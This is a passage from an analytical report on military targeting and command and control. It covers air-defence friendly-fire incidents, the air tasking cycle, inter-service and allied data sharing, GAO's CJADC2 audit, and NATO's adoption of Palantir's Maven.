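The Navy has a very similar system, Aegis, but favours human decisions, according to CSET. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at an unknown contact. If there was no time for that, the crew had to assume an unresponsive contact was an enemy.

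Having more people involved in the decision did not stop the *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air 655. Its crew apparently failed to take in correct data from Aegis, while the Patriot crews accepted wrong data from their own system. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. These few incidents can't show which service has the safer approach, because that would require knowing how many aircraft each one correctly left alone.

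### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Most air strikes can wait longer than a minute, and a joint force plans them in a 72-hour cycle. The cycle starts with the commander's guidance and leads to the air tasking order, which gives every aircraft its mission, times, call sign, radio frequencies and refuelling for a 24-hour period. The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War.

| Stage | Hours before the first flights | Product |
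|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The air commander's priorities |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Ranked target list |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | Master attack plan |
| Writing and sending the order | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order |

The target list locks 36 hours before the first flights. Adding a target after that can mean taking an aircraft from another mission, which changes the plans for its escorts and tankers, and then the rest of the plan. This repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, the overall commander of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become priorities, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom was there. The air headquarters keeps some aircraft ready for unexpected targets, but too few for dozens of changes.

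In their CSET paper, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose moving the target list out of spreadsheets and slides and into one shared database. At present, a planner with an outdated copy may still list a target that someone has since moved to the no-strike list. Software would then allocate the aircraft, much as delivery companies schedule their vans. The authors think this could take a few hours with human review, instead of 12 to 18. The software would also write the order. Experienced people would still choose the weapons and plan the individual missions, because the authors doubt software could do this reliably.

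They don't give a new length for the cycle. They say the software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but this figure appears to come from adding the lengths of overlapping stages (24 + 30 + 6). Those stages run from 60 hours to 12 hours before the first flights, which is 48 hours. Even if they took no time, the cycle would still last 24 hours, because the guidance takes 12 hours and another 12 pass between the finished order and the first flights.

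The main obstacle is a lack of data about the force itself. In one example, a target needs four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two available jets that can carry two each. The software would still have no data on whether the two pilots are qualified to use that missile unless someone asked the squadron. Putting such records in a central database would remove the need to ask, but it would also let headquarters choose the pilot, even though the squadron commander might know that one of the two has barely slept.

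### What a smaller staff may lose

The Army's 20-person targeting cell has made small staffs look attractive, and officers who no longer copy figures between spreadsheets could spend that time thinking. But a large staff gives more people a chance to object. Suppose each person who handles a target file has a 5 percent chance of knowing something that isn't in the database, such as that a military garage is now a clinic. Cutting the number of people from 20 to five lowers the chance that at least one of them knows from 64 percent to 23 percent.

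This calculation overstates the advantage of a large staff, because it assumes that people know different things and speak up. Many staff officers see only a small part of the file, and a junior one may keep quiet. A small staff could make up some of the difference by assigning one person to argue against each strike and by calling someone who knows the area. It would have to set aside time for this, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead leaders to underestimate how many people and how much time complex judgements need. They add that such underestimates could leave a force less able to cope when the software fails.

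The effect on future commanders would take longer to appear. Generations of officers learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check the information they received. A captain who has never built a target list by hand may become a general who can't tell when one looks wrong. Aviation has had this problem for years. CSET recounts that after an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, there was concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills by giving them fewer chances to take over in difficult situations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also cite studies that link heavy use of AI tools to lower scores in critical thinking. This is only a correlation, and people who think less critically may use the tools more. Regular exercises with the software switched off would give officers practice whether or not AI tools weaken critical thinking, and would show a headquarters which tasks it can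 no longer do without the software.

### Surveys of officers' trust in AI

How much commanders delegate to software will depend partly on how much they trust it. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support adopting AI-enabled military technology without trusting it. An officer may feel obliged to use whatever the service buys, so widespread use of a system doesn't show that its users trust it.

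Kahn and colleagues' experiment with West Point cadets measured behaviour instead of opinion, but the cadets had never held engagement authority, so it can't show what they would let a machine decide alone. The label "extensively tested" persuaded the cadets, but it would also have applied to Patriot, whose crews in 2003 had not learned what the tests had found.

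## Linking the armed services of one country

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 couldn't see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. But two services of one country can struggle to share a picture even when all the equipment has arrived, because each service bought its own radars, computers and radios, mostly to do its own job.

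Suppose an Army radar on a hill detects a cruise missile flying low towards a port at 250 metres a second. A Navy ship near the port carries interceptors that could stop the missile, but the missile is still below the horizon of the ship's radar. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026) puts the time from detecting such a missile to intercepting it at 60 to 90 seconds. In that time the missile flies 15 to 22.5 kilometres, and the Army's report has to reach the ship in time for the crew to use it.

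### One report from an Army radar to a Navy ship

The report can lose precision as soon as it enters a standard message, which works like a form with boxes of a fixed size. Suppose the Army's format stores latitude in 20 binary digits. This divides the distance from pole to pole into about a million steps of 19 metres each. If the ship's format has only 16 digits, each step is 305 metres, and rounding alone can move the missile about 150 metres north or south. (The formats in this example are invented.)

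Translation can also change a label's meaning. If the Army labels the missile "suspect" but the ship's format offers only "hostile" and "unknown", the translating software has to use one of those. "Hostile" would overstate the evidence, and "unknown" would leave out the Army's suspicion.

The time stamp should record when the radar detected the missile. If the report takes four seconds to arrive, the missile has flown a kilometre, which the ship's computer can correct for. But if the translating computer replaces the original time with its own, which is two seconds later, the ship will place the missile 500 metres behind its true position. That error exceeds the 283-metre matching limit used earlier, so the software would open a second track when the ship's own radar picked up the missile.

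Each service also numbers its own tracks, so the translating computer must keep a list matching Army numbers to Navy numbers. If the computer restarts and loses the list, the missile may get a new number halfway through the engagement, as did the airliner tracked by the *Vincennes*. The ship's network may also send the Army's report back by another route, and the Army's software could count it twice unless the message names the original radar.

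A security label determines which networks may carry the report. A filter between two networks may remove some details or hold the message until a person reviews it, and a one-minute review could use up all the time available. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that moving data between classification levels causes some of the longest delays, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*. The services' authority to classify data doesn't include the authority to move it between levels.

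Finally, the ship has to acknowledge the report. "Received" can mean that a computer has stored the message, that an officer has read it, or that the ship will fire. If the Army assumes the ship will fire when a computer has only stored the message, it is possible that neither will fire. If no acknowledgement arrives, both might fire and waste an interceptor.

People have traditionally done much of this work by hand. The U.S. Army's *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster* describes soldiers and airmen watching many chat windows and copying the data across. In Dickstein's *Creating a 'kill web'* (2024), Army Major John Donaho says that a target visible for 10 or 20 minutes leaves no time for "15 telephone operators along the way". If each operator took 40 seconds, relaying the message would take 10 minutes. However, an operator who hears "suspect" can ask what it means, while software needs a rule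 for the term in advance.

### Data links, gateways and shared data layers

A tactical data link is a digital network, usually carried by radio, that exchanges messages from a fixed catalogue. The messages are short, so they need little radio capacity. Their fixed layout lets every receiver locate values such as speed or altitude. But a new kind of information may need a new message, which engineers then have to add to every system on the link.

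US forces use several message standards. A product sheet from the defence company SNC (2023) lists one for Link 16, which connects aircraft, ships and air-defence units, and another for the Variable Message Format, which the Army uses for fire missions. It also lists a third just for forwarding messages between links.

A gateway is a computer that belongs to two networks and rewrites messages from one in the format of the other. The U.S. Army article describes a trial meant to convert an Air Force message into the Army's format in real time, with no person in between. Engineers had done this many times in a laboratory, but never in an operational setting.

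Gateways between pairs of systems become hard to maintain as the number of systems grows, because n systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. GAO says that full command and control of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems. With a shared data layer, each system translates its data once into a common format that the others can read, so 200 systems need only 200 translators.

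The Army is building such a layer into its Next-Generation Command and Control system. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, that every level of the division can use it. But if the common format leaves out "suspect", every system loses that distinction, not just one pair.

A shared data store also needs strict access controls. An internal Army memo of September 2025, which Reuters reported the following month, rated an early prototype of the system "very high risk". It warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The Army replied that its review process had helped it find and reduce such weaknesses. The memo doesn't establish how secure the current version is.

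Shared layers won't remove the need for gateways. The Pentagon's AI office told GAO that the department will not have a single data repository or integration layer, so gateways will have to connect the separate ones.

### The Joint Track Management Capability bridge

The Missile Defense Agency's Joint Track Management Capability (JTMC) bridge is a gateway for fire-control data, which must be precise enough and updated often enough to guide a weapon. A map symbol, by contrast, can be a few hundred metres out and still be useful. According to Collins (2026), the agency's director, the bridge is designed to connect the weapons, sensors and fire-control networks of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force.

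In the port example, the radar feeds the Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). The ship is part of the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, which the Department of Defense describes as a live system that combines data from radars and other sensors on ships and aircraft. The defence news site Warrior Maven explains that the bridge passes the track from the Army network to the Navy one, and then to Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. In principle, the ship could then prepare to fire before its own radar detects the missile.

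The agency tested the bridge at White Sands, New Mexico, in July 2021. The bridge joined two fire-control networks and brought in data from a Marine Corps radar, while a second gateway added data from two F-35 fighters, according to Nextgov's *Missile Defense Agency Moves Closer to Joint Interoperability Vision with Recent Test* (2021). Two Army radars also contributed, and a Patriot intercepted a cruise missile even though one of the two missiles in the test carried a jammer, according to Dahlgren's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* (2021).

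The jamming made this a fairly demanding test of the connection. But a test with two missiles over a test range can't establish how well the network would distinguish enemy missiles from thousands of friendly flights, which Patriot had trouble doing in 2003. The test also didn't require one service to ask another for a weapon, because the interceptor belonged to the Army.

The bridge is due to enter service in 2027 or 2028 with the Army and Navy networks and the Air Force's Tactical Operations Center-Light. Collins (2025) gave the same dates a year earlier, so the published schedule has held so far. Two functions that matter to a commander, combining the identification evidence from all sensors and coordinating engagements across the force, are still in development. Until they are ready, the bridge can help the ship locate an object, but it gives less help in identifying the object or deciding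 who should fire at it.

### Who may order another service's weapon to fire

Even if the report reaches the ship intact, the Army officer at the radar can't order the ship to fire. The ship normally answers to the maritime component commander, who may be saving its interceptors in case the fleet is attacked. The joint force commander can give someone else tactical control of the ship, which is the right to direct it for a particular task, or can leave the ship under the maritime commander's control and order that commander to support the defence of the port.

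The commanders have to settle this before the missile appears. For example, they could agree that the ship will fire at any missile heading for the port as long as it keeps 12 interceptors for itself. Software can count the interceptors, but the commanders would have to choose the number 12 by judging how much risk the fleet should take to protect the port.

The interceptor also needs a clear path. A joint force commander usually puts one officer, often the air component commander, in charge of the airspace. That officer publishes routes and restricted zones in an airspace control order. Lockheed Martin's prototype battle manager for the defence of Guam can read such orders, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Demos AI Battle Manager for Guam Defense*. But an order published that morning won't include a rescue helicopter's change of course five minutes ago, so someone still needs a live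 picture of the airspace and the authority to approve the shot.

Two commanders may also want the same weapon. Suppose the ship has one land-attack missile, equally likely to destroy either of two targets. The land commander wants it for a launcher that threatens the port, and the maritime commander wants it for a coastal radar that guides attacks on ships. Each scores the targets:

| | Launcher | Coastal radar |
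|---|---|---|
| Land commander | 10 | 4 |
| Maritime commander | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Software that averages the scores would send the missile to the launcher. But if the maritime commander had scored the radar at 12 instead of 9, its average would have been 8 and the missile would have gone to the radar, so averaging rewards commanders who exaggerate. It also gives both commanders an equal say, which the joint force commander may not want while the port is under attack.

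Dickstein reports that Vice Admiral Michael Boyle, who led the Navy's part in the Army's 2024 Project Convergence exercise, told reporters that connected services could draw from "a single magazine across the joint force". Without the connection, he said, they might target the same object two or three times. He is probably right about the waste, but someone would still have to decide which service gets the missiles when few are left.

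The Pentagon wants software to help manage such permissions. One of the 12 functions in its 2024 requirements for CJADC2 covers managing authorities such as rules of engagement, according to GAO. Rasch, an Army general who oversaw the Guam programme, told senators about a planned joint battle manager that would sit above Aegis, IBCS and two other command systems and use AI to improve how they work together. It could recommend pairing an Army radar with a Navy interceptor, but the officer who receives the recommendation can act on it only with authority over both.

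### GAO's audit of CJADC2

GAO published its audit of CJADC2 in April 2025, after more than two years of work. The auditors examined classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. This method was well suited to finding out whether the organisations shared a plan, but it did not measure how fast or accurately their systems passed a track.

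The Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment or tracking progress, although it had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal year 2025. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the original slogan of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. The 2024 requirements gave the services a clearer goal, but several combatant commands still couldn't explain how their projects contributed to it.

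The services and commands were therefore building largely separate systems. In operations centres, analysts still copied data from one system into another, which GAO calls the "swivel chair" approach. Units that ran successful experiments often recorded their lessons but didn't share them widely, so other units risked solving the same problems again.

The auditors also found that data was often classified more highly than necessary. A restrictive label is hard to remove, even when officials agree that sharing would be in the country's interest. The officials they interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution, and the leaders of CJADC2 said the problem was outside their remit. This seems the most serious finding for a commander, because a better gateway doesn't help when the rules forbid sharing the data.

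GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon create a framework with measures of progress, set up a way to share lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of programmes could serve as the framework once it matured. In mid-2026 GAO still listed all three as open, meaning it had not confirmed that the Pentagon had carried them out, though some work may have been done. Deputy Secretary Feinberg's directive of March 2026 tells the services what to connect to by making Maven central to CJADC2, but it doesn't measure whether the connections work.

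### One system and one supplier

While GAO waited for a framework, the services were adopting Maven. A senior official told Harper that the Pentagon is extending it to all commands and to the National Guard Bureau. The Marine Corps' old licence covered only certain units on the military's secret-level network, but its October licence also covers the reserves and every applicable network, according to Terrill. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit.

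An exercise also connected Maven to the Air Force's Tactical Operations Center-Light, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force TOC-L enhances joint force C2*. Maven mainly serves staffs who plan over minutes or hours, so it does not replace the links that must deliver a track to a ship within seconds.

Maven has replaced several older systems and is also spreading into logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. An Army officer who joins a joint headquarters may now find familiar software there, and planners can see whether a strike would use up missiles that another service needs.

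Using fewer systems can also make the work more reliable. If a task needs eight systems that each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, all eight will be available together only 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). A single system that works 99 percent of the time would do better. But when it failed, for a total of about 88 hours a year, every user would lose everything at once, whereas a failure among the eight would usually leave the staff with seven working systems. An enemy would therefore have good reason to attack while the single system was down.

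Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) points out that connections give an attacker more ways in. Links that work in training may also fail under jamming. A headquarters needs its own computers in case it loses contact with a distant data centre. The Pentagon told Harper that secure computing power was one of its biggest challenges and that it wanted portable computing units for forces in the field.

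The business risk is vendor lock, where a customer can't change suppliers without great cost or disruption. Officials from several organisations raised this risk with GAO because the Pentagon's AI office was relying on one contractor's software in its experiments. Proprietary interfaces increase the risk by limiting which other programs the government can connect, though the office said its efforts to improve the interfaces were succeeding.

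Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion, and that the Army now manages all Maven contracts. A single large buyer may get better prices, but it has less bargaining power if it can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers. Terrill describes Maven as government-owned, which would help most if the government also had the code, the data and people who could maintain them without Palantir.

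The Pentagon could test how dependent it is on Maven's current supplier by asking another company to load Maven's data and support one headquarters for a day. The time needed to prepare would roughly show how long a real change of supplier would take.

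## Sharing data and a common picture with allies

If the ship near the port belonged to an ally, engineers could translate the Army's track for it in the same way, but an American official would first have to approve sharing the track with that ally. Officials often share only part of what the US staff knows. The ally might get a symbol showing the launcher's position on its map, while the satellite photograph used to place that symbol stays on a US network.

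### Why the evidence stays behind

Secrecy rules protect the source as well as the content. A sharp photograph reveals how small an object the satellite can pick out, and an intercepted call reveals that someone is listening to that phone. A symbol on a map reveals much less, so a staff can share its conclusion with allies and withhold the evidence.

US documents carry markings that control who may read them. NOFORN bars all foreign nationals, while "REL TO" lists the countries that may receive the document. Under originator control, recipients must ask the agency that produced the information before passing it on. Allies apply a similar rule to each other, so the United States normally needs Britain's consent before giving British intelligence to Poland. Sharing a track that combines reports from three countries may require permission from all three.

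Even when material is marked "REL TO" (releasable to) an ally, US intelligence agencies sometimes require another approval before Space Command can send it, according to GAO's *Space Operations*. The armed forces and the intelligence agencies follow separate disclosure policies, as C4ISRNET's *US must be transparent about realistic prospects for cooperation in space* explains.

These limits can undermine an allied officer's authority. Senior exchange officers in a US-led space operation told GAO that they had to hand tasks to junior American colleagues because they could not see the relevant material themselves. Space is an unusually secretive field, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. But it affects even close partners. Defense One (2025) reports that Australian officials also voiced concern, although Australia shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand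 in the Five Eyes alliance.

### One image through a disclosure decision

At 02:00 an American satellite photographs the launcher. An allied brigade has a missile in range, and its commander wants to see the image before firing. The request goes to a foreign disclosure officer, who handles releases to other countries. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes the procedure for arms sales, and a battlefield image would probably go through similar steps:

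1. The officer finds out which agency owns the image and what its markings allow.
2. The officer looks for a policy or precedent that covers this kind of image and this country. If there is one, the officer may be able to approve the release immediately.
3. If there isn't, the officer can ask for an exception or look for a version that needs none, such as a blurred copy.
4. An exception to the national disclosure policy goes to a committee of military, diplomatic and intelligence officials, which has ten days to review it.
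5. Someone sends the approved image over a network that the ally can use.

The brigade's own targeting software may need only seconds to recommend a strike. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has also cut the time it takes to pass a target digitally to a Marine missile unit from 743 minutes in an early exercise to under a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

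| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Passing a target digitally, early exercise | 743 minutes |
| Passing a target digitally, after improvements | under 1 minute |
| Launcher stays in place (invented example) | 40 minutes |
| Committee review of an exception | up to 10 days, or 14,400 minutes |

The comparison is rough, because the ten days apply to requests that no existing rule covers. Urgent requests can also move faster. GAO found that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, officials finished some reviews within hours, but they relied on overtime and put off other work. There is little public evidence on how long reviews of battlefield images take. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026) is classified and has no public version.

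The brigade is most likely to get the image in time if someone wrote a release rule before the war. US officials call such rules anticipatory policies. A commander who expects to pass launchers to an ally should therefore ask months ahead for permission to share the images, with limits on their detail and age. Officials told GAO that one intelligence agency gave blanket approval to share certain types of information with a few allies.

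Someone also has to be available to apply the rule. The Space Force staff at Central Command had no disclosure officer of their own, so they borrowed officers who lacked expertise in space and delayed or refused requests out of caution.

Commercial satellite images can get around the problem because they are unclassified. The Space Force runs a cell that shares commercial data about objects in space without a disclosure review. However, the cell operated only five days a week, and officials said the military could not use the cell's data for operations because the data might not meet military standards. A commercial image could still help the brigade check the area around the launcher if a satellite had passed over recently.

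### Software for disclosure decisions

Maven has a feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. According to unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, it tracks requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. It also uses a language model to help officers search a library of disclosure policies. CSIS thinks this could speed up sharing, but does not report any measured time savings.

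Routine requests would probably benefit most. GAO reports that one official estimated that over 70 percent of arms-sales cases continue existing sales. If the share were the same for images, 70 of 100 requests in a night would be routine. At 20 minutes each, all 100 would take about 33 hours of officers' time. Cutting the routine ones to two minutes each would reduce the total to about 12 hours. The other 30 requests would still need someone with authority to decide.

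An officer who wrongly withholds an image can release it later, but cannot undo a wrongful release. Software that misapplies a policy could also repeat the mistake on every similar image. And a hundred images that are harmless individually may together reveal when the satellite passes overhead, so the software would have to account for what it had already released.

### Role-based filters and mission networks

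Once officials have decided what each country may see, software can apply the decision to a shared map. It compares the label on each item with the user's nationality, clearance and job, and displays only what that user may see. American and British participants shared data this way in a 2024 exercise, according to DefenseScoop's *Achieving digital integration across allies* (2024). Two employees of a company that sells targeting software wrote the article, so they have an interest in praising the method. They are more convincing when they admit that the harder problem was getting companies to share data with each other, because nobody had set a common standard.

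A filter can also hide information the ally needs for safety. If a US special forces team is 300 metres from the launcher and its position is marked NOFORN, the allied commander's map shows empty desert there. The Americans could mark a no-strike zone without giving the reason, though the ally could infer from the zone that something was there.

A coalition can instead set up a mission partner network, a separate network at an agreed level of secrecy that holds only what its members may share. NATO forces in Afghanistan adopted such a network in 2010, after years of working on separate national systems.

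NATO's Federated Mission Networking grew out of that experience. It is a set of common standards and procedures, which the participating countries update in stages called spirals. Each country builds and runs its own part of the network and connects it to the others for a particular operation, so the coalition shouldn't have to design a new network for every war. The standards don't determine what a country may put on the network, so someone must still decide whether to disclose the satellite image.

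Officials at three US commands told GAO that countries typically share less information about space in a broad forum than with a single partner. A NATO commander may therefore have one picture to share with the other 31 members and a fuller one to share with two or three.

### Two commanders with "the same" picture

An American and an allied commander may look at the same launcher symbol and have very different information behind it. This invented example uses the detectors from the earlier case of 100 launchers among 10,000 objects:

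| | US headquarters | Allied headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Drone video and satellite image | Drone video |
| Chance that it is a launcher | 95% | 31% |
| Typical position error | 20 metres | 100 metres |
| Last observation | 2 minutes ago | 25 minutes ago |
| Image-recognition model | Current version | Last year's version |

The American commander has good reason to propose a strike, and the ally has good reason to refuse. If neither knows what information the other has, the American may think the ally is timid, and the ally may think the American is reckless. Their estimates of civilian harm may also differ, because the allied staff has to consider a much larger area around the launcher.

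Sharing the 95 percent figure without the evidence behind it can also lead to double counting. The allied software may combine the figure with the drone video, which the American figure already includes. That would multiply the odds by 45 again and raise the calculated probability to 99.9 percent.

Two headquarters with the same video can have different maps if they use different versions of a model. The newer version may detect a launcher under a net that the older one misses. Even with the same version, the maps can differ if one headquarters shows every object above 50 percent confidence and the other sets the limit at 80.

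Before a joint decision, the commanders could compare the details in the table and ask whether the American figure already includes the ally's own reports. Most of this information reveals little about the sources. An exact position error might reveal how good a satellite is, but giving it as "better than 50 metres" might be enough for the ally to choose a weapon.

### Sharing and checking models

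Sharing a recognition model can be harder than sharing one of its detections, because the country that built the model has good reason to keep it secret. Engineers may have trained it on classified images, and an expert can sometimes work out from a model what was in its training data. An enemy who obtained the model could also test camouflage against it until it no longer recognised a launcher.

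Even an ally that receives the model may get poor results. If the training images came from American satellites looking straight down, the model may make more errors on video that an allied drone records at an angle. The US Air Force's missile detector failed in a similar way when the viewing angle changed.

An ally could test the model on its own images without seeing how the model works. But if the model runs on a US network, the ally has to show the Americans those images, which may be secret too. The ally also needs enough images to estimate the model's accuracy reliably.

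A software update can make an ally's test results out of date. In the 2024 exercise, developers changed some of the software ten times in one day, according to DefenseScoop. Quick repairs are useful in a war, but an ally that had tested the morning's version would be using a different one by the evening. The supplier could at least report each change and let the ally repeat its test before using the new version.

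### NATO's version of Maven

NATO completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The customer was Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO announced the purchase on 14 April and planned to start using the system within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO didn't disclose the contract's value.

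NATO bought Maven in six months, one of the quickest procurements in its history, and considered only one supplier (Rozouvan, 2025, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). It planned to demonstrate Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise but not to test it formally alongside other systems, for what an official called technical reasons. NATO therefore bought Maven without first running a test that could have shown how well it worked with the allies' equipment.

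By March 2026 Maven was running at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at the joint command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. The joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start installing it in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said in an interview that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

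The director of NATO's Maven task force, Colonel Arnel David, was more enthusiastic at a conference later that spring. He said his team had integrated 15 systems in under a year and that users had built almost 50 applications, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). He also said Maven was the alliance's most advanced platform for controlling who may see what. These figures come from the programme's own director and measure how much NATO has connected and built, not whether commanders get a more accurate picture.

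David also said his team was moving to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which would pass target data from one country's sensor to another country's weapon. This is still a goal, and the participating countries would have to agree in advance what data to share from each sensor and who may order the strike.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web and ASGARD

Britain is building the Digital Targeting Web, a national system that it also wants to connect with allies. The government announced it in 2025 as part of its Strategic Defence Review, with more than £1 billion in funding. The system is meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the British services, so that a ship might find a target and an aircraft, drone or cyber unit might attack it.

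ASGARD, the British Army's contribution, combines drones and other sensors with software that helps soldiers find targets and choose weapons. In May 2025 the Army tried out an early version in Estonia, where British troops serve in a multinational NATO force. The government said ASGARD had cut the time for targeting decisions from hours to minutes, but that claim is about an exercise and doesn't cover how often the decisions were right.

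| System | Done | Still an aim |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven | In use at two headquarters by March 2026 | Passing targets from one country's sensors to another's weapons |
| ASGARD | Early version tried in Estonia in May 2025 | Helping to double the Army's lethality by 2027 and triple it by 2030 |
| Digital Targeting Web | Funding announced in 2025 | A working system in 2027 |

The Army would have to define "lethality" before anyone could check whether it had doubled. The connection to allies would need a separate test. For example, a British drone could find a target for an Estonian battery while each country applied its real disclosure rules. If the organisers relaxed those rules for the test, they would learn whether the equipment worked but not whether the battery would receive the target data in a war.

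### The European debate about an American supplier

NATO has struggled with incompatible equipment for decades. Breaking Defense cites secure radios and even fuel nozzles as examples. The case for buying Maven is that the 32 members would share one platform and wouldn't need a gateway between every pair of national systems.

But NATO would then depend on an American company, and a US government might try to restrict the system during a political dispute. This is more worrying when transatlantic relations are tense. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that Washington can force a company's model out of US military systems for reasons unrelated to the allies. If NATO's version used the same model, NATO staff might have to switch too.

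Some European countries are looking for alternatives to Palantir's products. The Dutch House of Representatives called for one within two years, and France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise, according to AFCEA. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. David blamed a misinformation campaign against Palantir and said there was "nothing negative" about NATO's programme.

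David's answer is too sweeping, because a customer can worry about dependence without being misinformed. His better argument was that companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain had connected their products to Maven. This gives NATO more choice over individual tools. But a French tool that runs inside Maven would stop working there if Maven stopped working, so adding such tools doesn't remove the dependence on Palantir.

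A European system would take years to develop and would still have to exchange data with the Americans, who supply much of NATO's satellite intelligence. Europe could control the software and still depend on US images. A sensible minimum would be for NATO to keep its data in a format that another system can read, and for national headquarters to keep practising without Maven.

### Identifying friendly forces

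Coalition members also have to tell each other where their own forces are. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal from a friendly radar or fighter. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply doesn't prove that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, as the Tornado's probably did in 2003, or the two countries may have loaded different codes.

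For example, an area might have 1,000 friendly aircraft and ten enemy ones. If 30 of the friendly aircraft (3 percent) and all ten enemy aircraft fail to answer, only ten of the 40 silent aircraft are hostile. If allies share flight plans that identify 27 of the 30 silent friendly aircraft, 13 unidentified aircraft remain, ten of them hostile. Firing at all 13 would still destroy three friendly aircraft.

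Sharing flight plans is risky because an enemy who obtained them would know when an attack was coming. A country might therefore give its ally only the route and time, not the target. That is enough for the ally's crews to recognise the aircraft, as long as they receive it before take-off and get updates if the route changes.

On 2 March 2026, shortly after 7 a.m. local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters taking part in the war against Iran, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and says the cause was under investigation.

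The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles at the jets after a misidentification, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and classed the jets as hostile when they appeared on radar. Both outlets repeat the *Journal*'s report, so they count as one source. That report is compatible with CENTCOM's statement, since air defences can include fighters, but CENTCOM declined to comment further.

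None of these accounts explains why the Kuwaitis mistook the jets for enemy aircraft, or mentions any role for AI. If the transponders or codes failed, the remedy is better equipment and checks before take-off. If the Kuwaitis didn't have the flight plan, the two countries need to share more. But if the pilot had the right information and fired anyway, more data would not have prevented the shootdown.

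## National rules and vetoes in a coalition strike

Even if the allied brigade receives the satellite image and its commander agrees that the object is a launcher, the brigade's own government may have forbidden it to fire there. Each country in a coalition has its own laws and political limits, and can hold its forces back from a particular strike.

### What a government hands over

Full command covers everything about a force, including its administration and discipline. By NATO's definition it exists only within a country's own armed services, so no coalition commander ever has it. A government that sends eight fighters to a coalition transfers a smaller share of authority. NATO's *AJP-3(B)* (2011), an earlier edition of the alliance's manual on operations, has sections on the degrees of authority and on the transfer. The main levels are:

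| Level | What the coalition commander may do with the eight fighters |
|---|---|
| Operational command | Give them missions, move them or reassign them to another headquarters |
| Operational control | Direct them in missions limited by purpose, time or place, but not split the unit up for separate tasks |
| Tactical control | Direct their movements for a local task, such as covering one convoy |

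*JP 3-16*, the US manual on multinational operations, explains that forces in a coalition have two chains of command. The order to strike comes down the coalition's chain, and a refusal can come down the national one. Sometimes one officer has to serve both purposes. According to a French statement in Airwars' *Military Reports*, a French general who spent a year in the campaign against Islamic State commanded the French troops there and also had to ensure that French forces were used properly.

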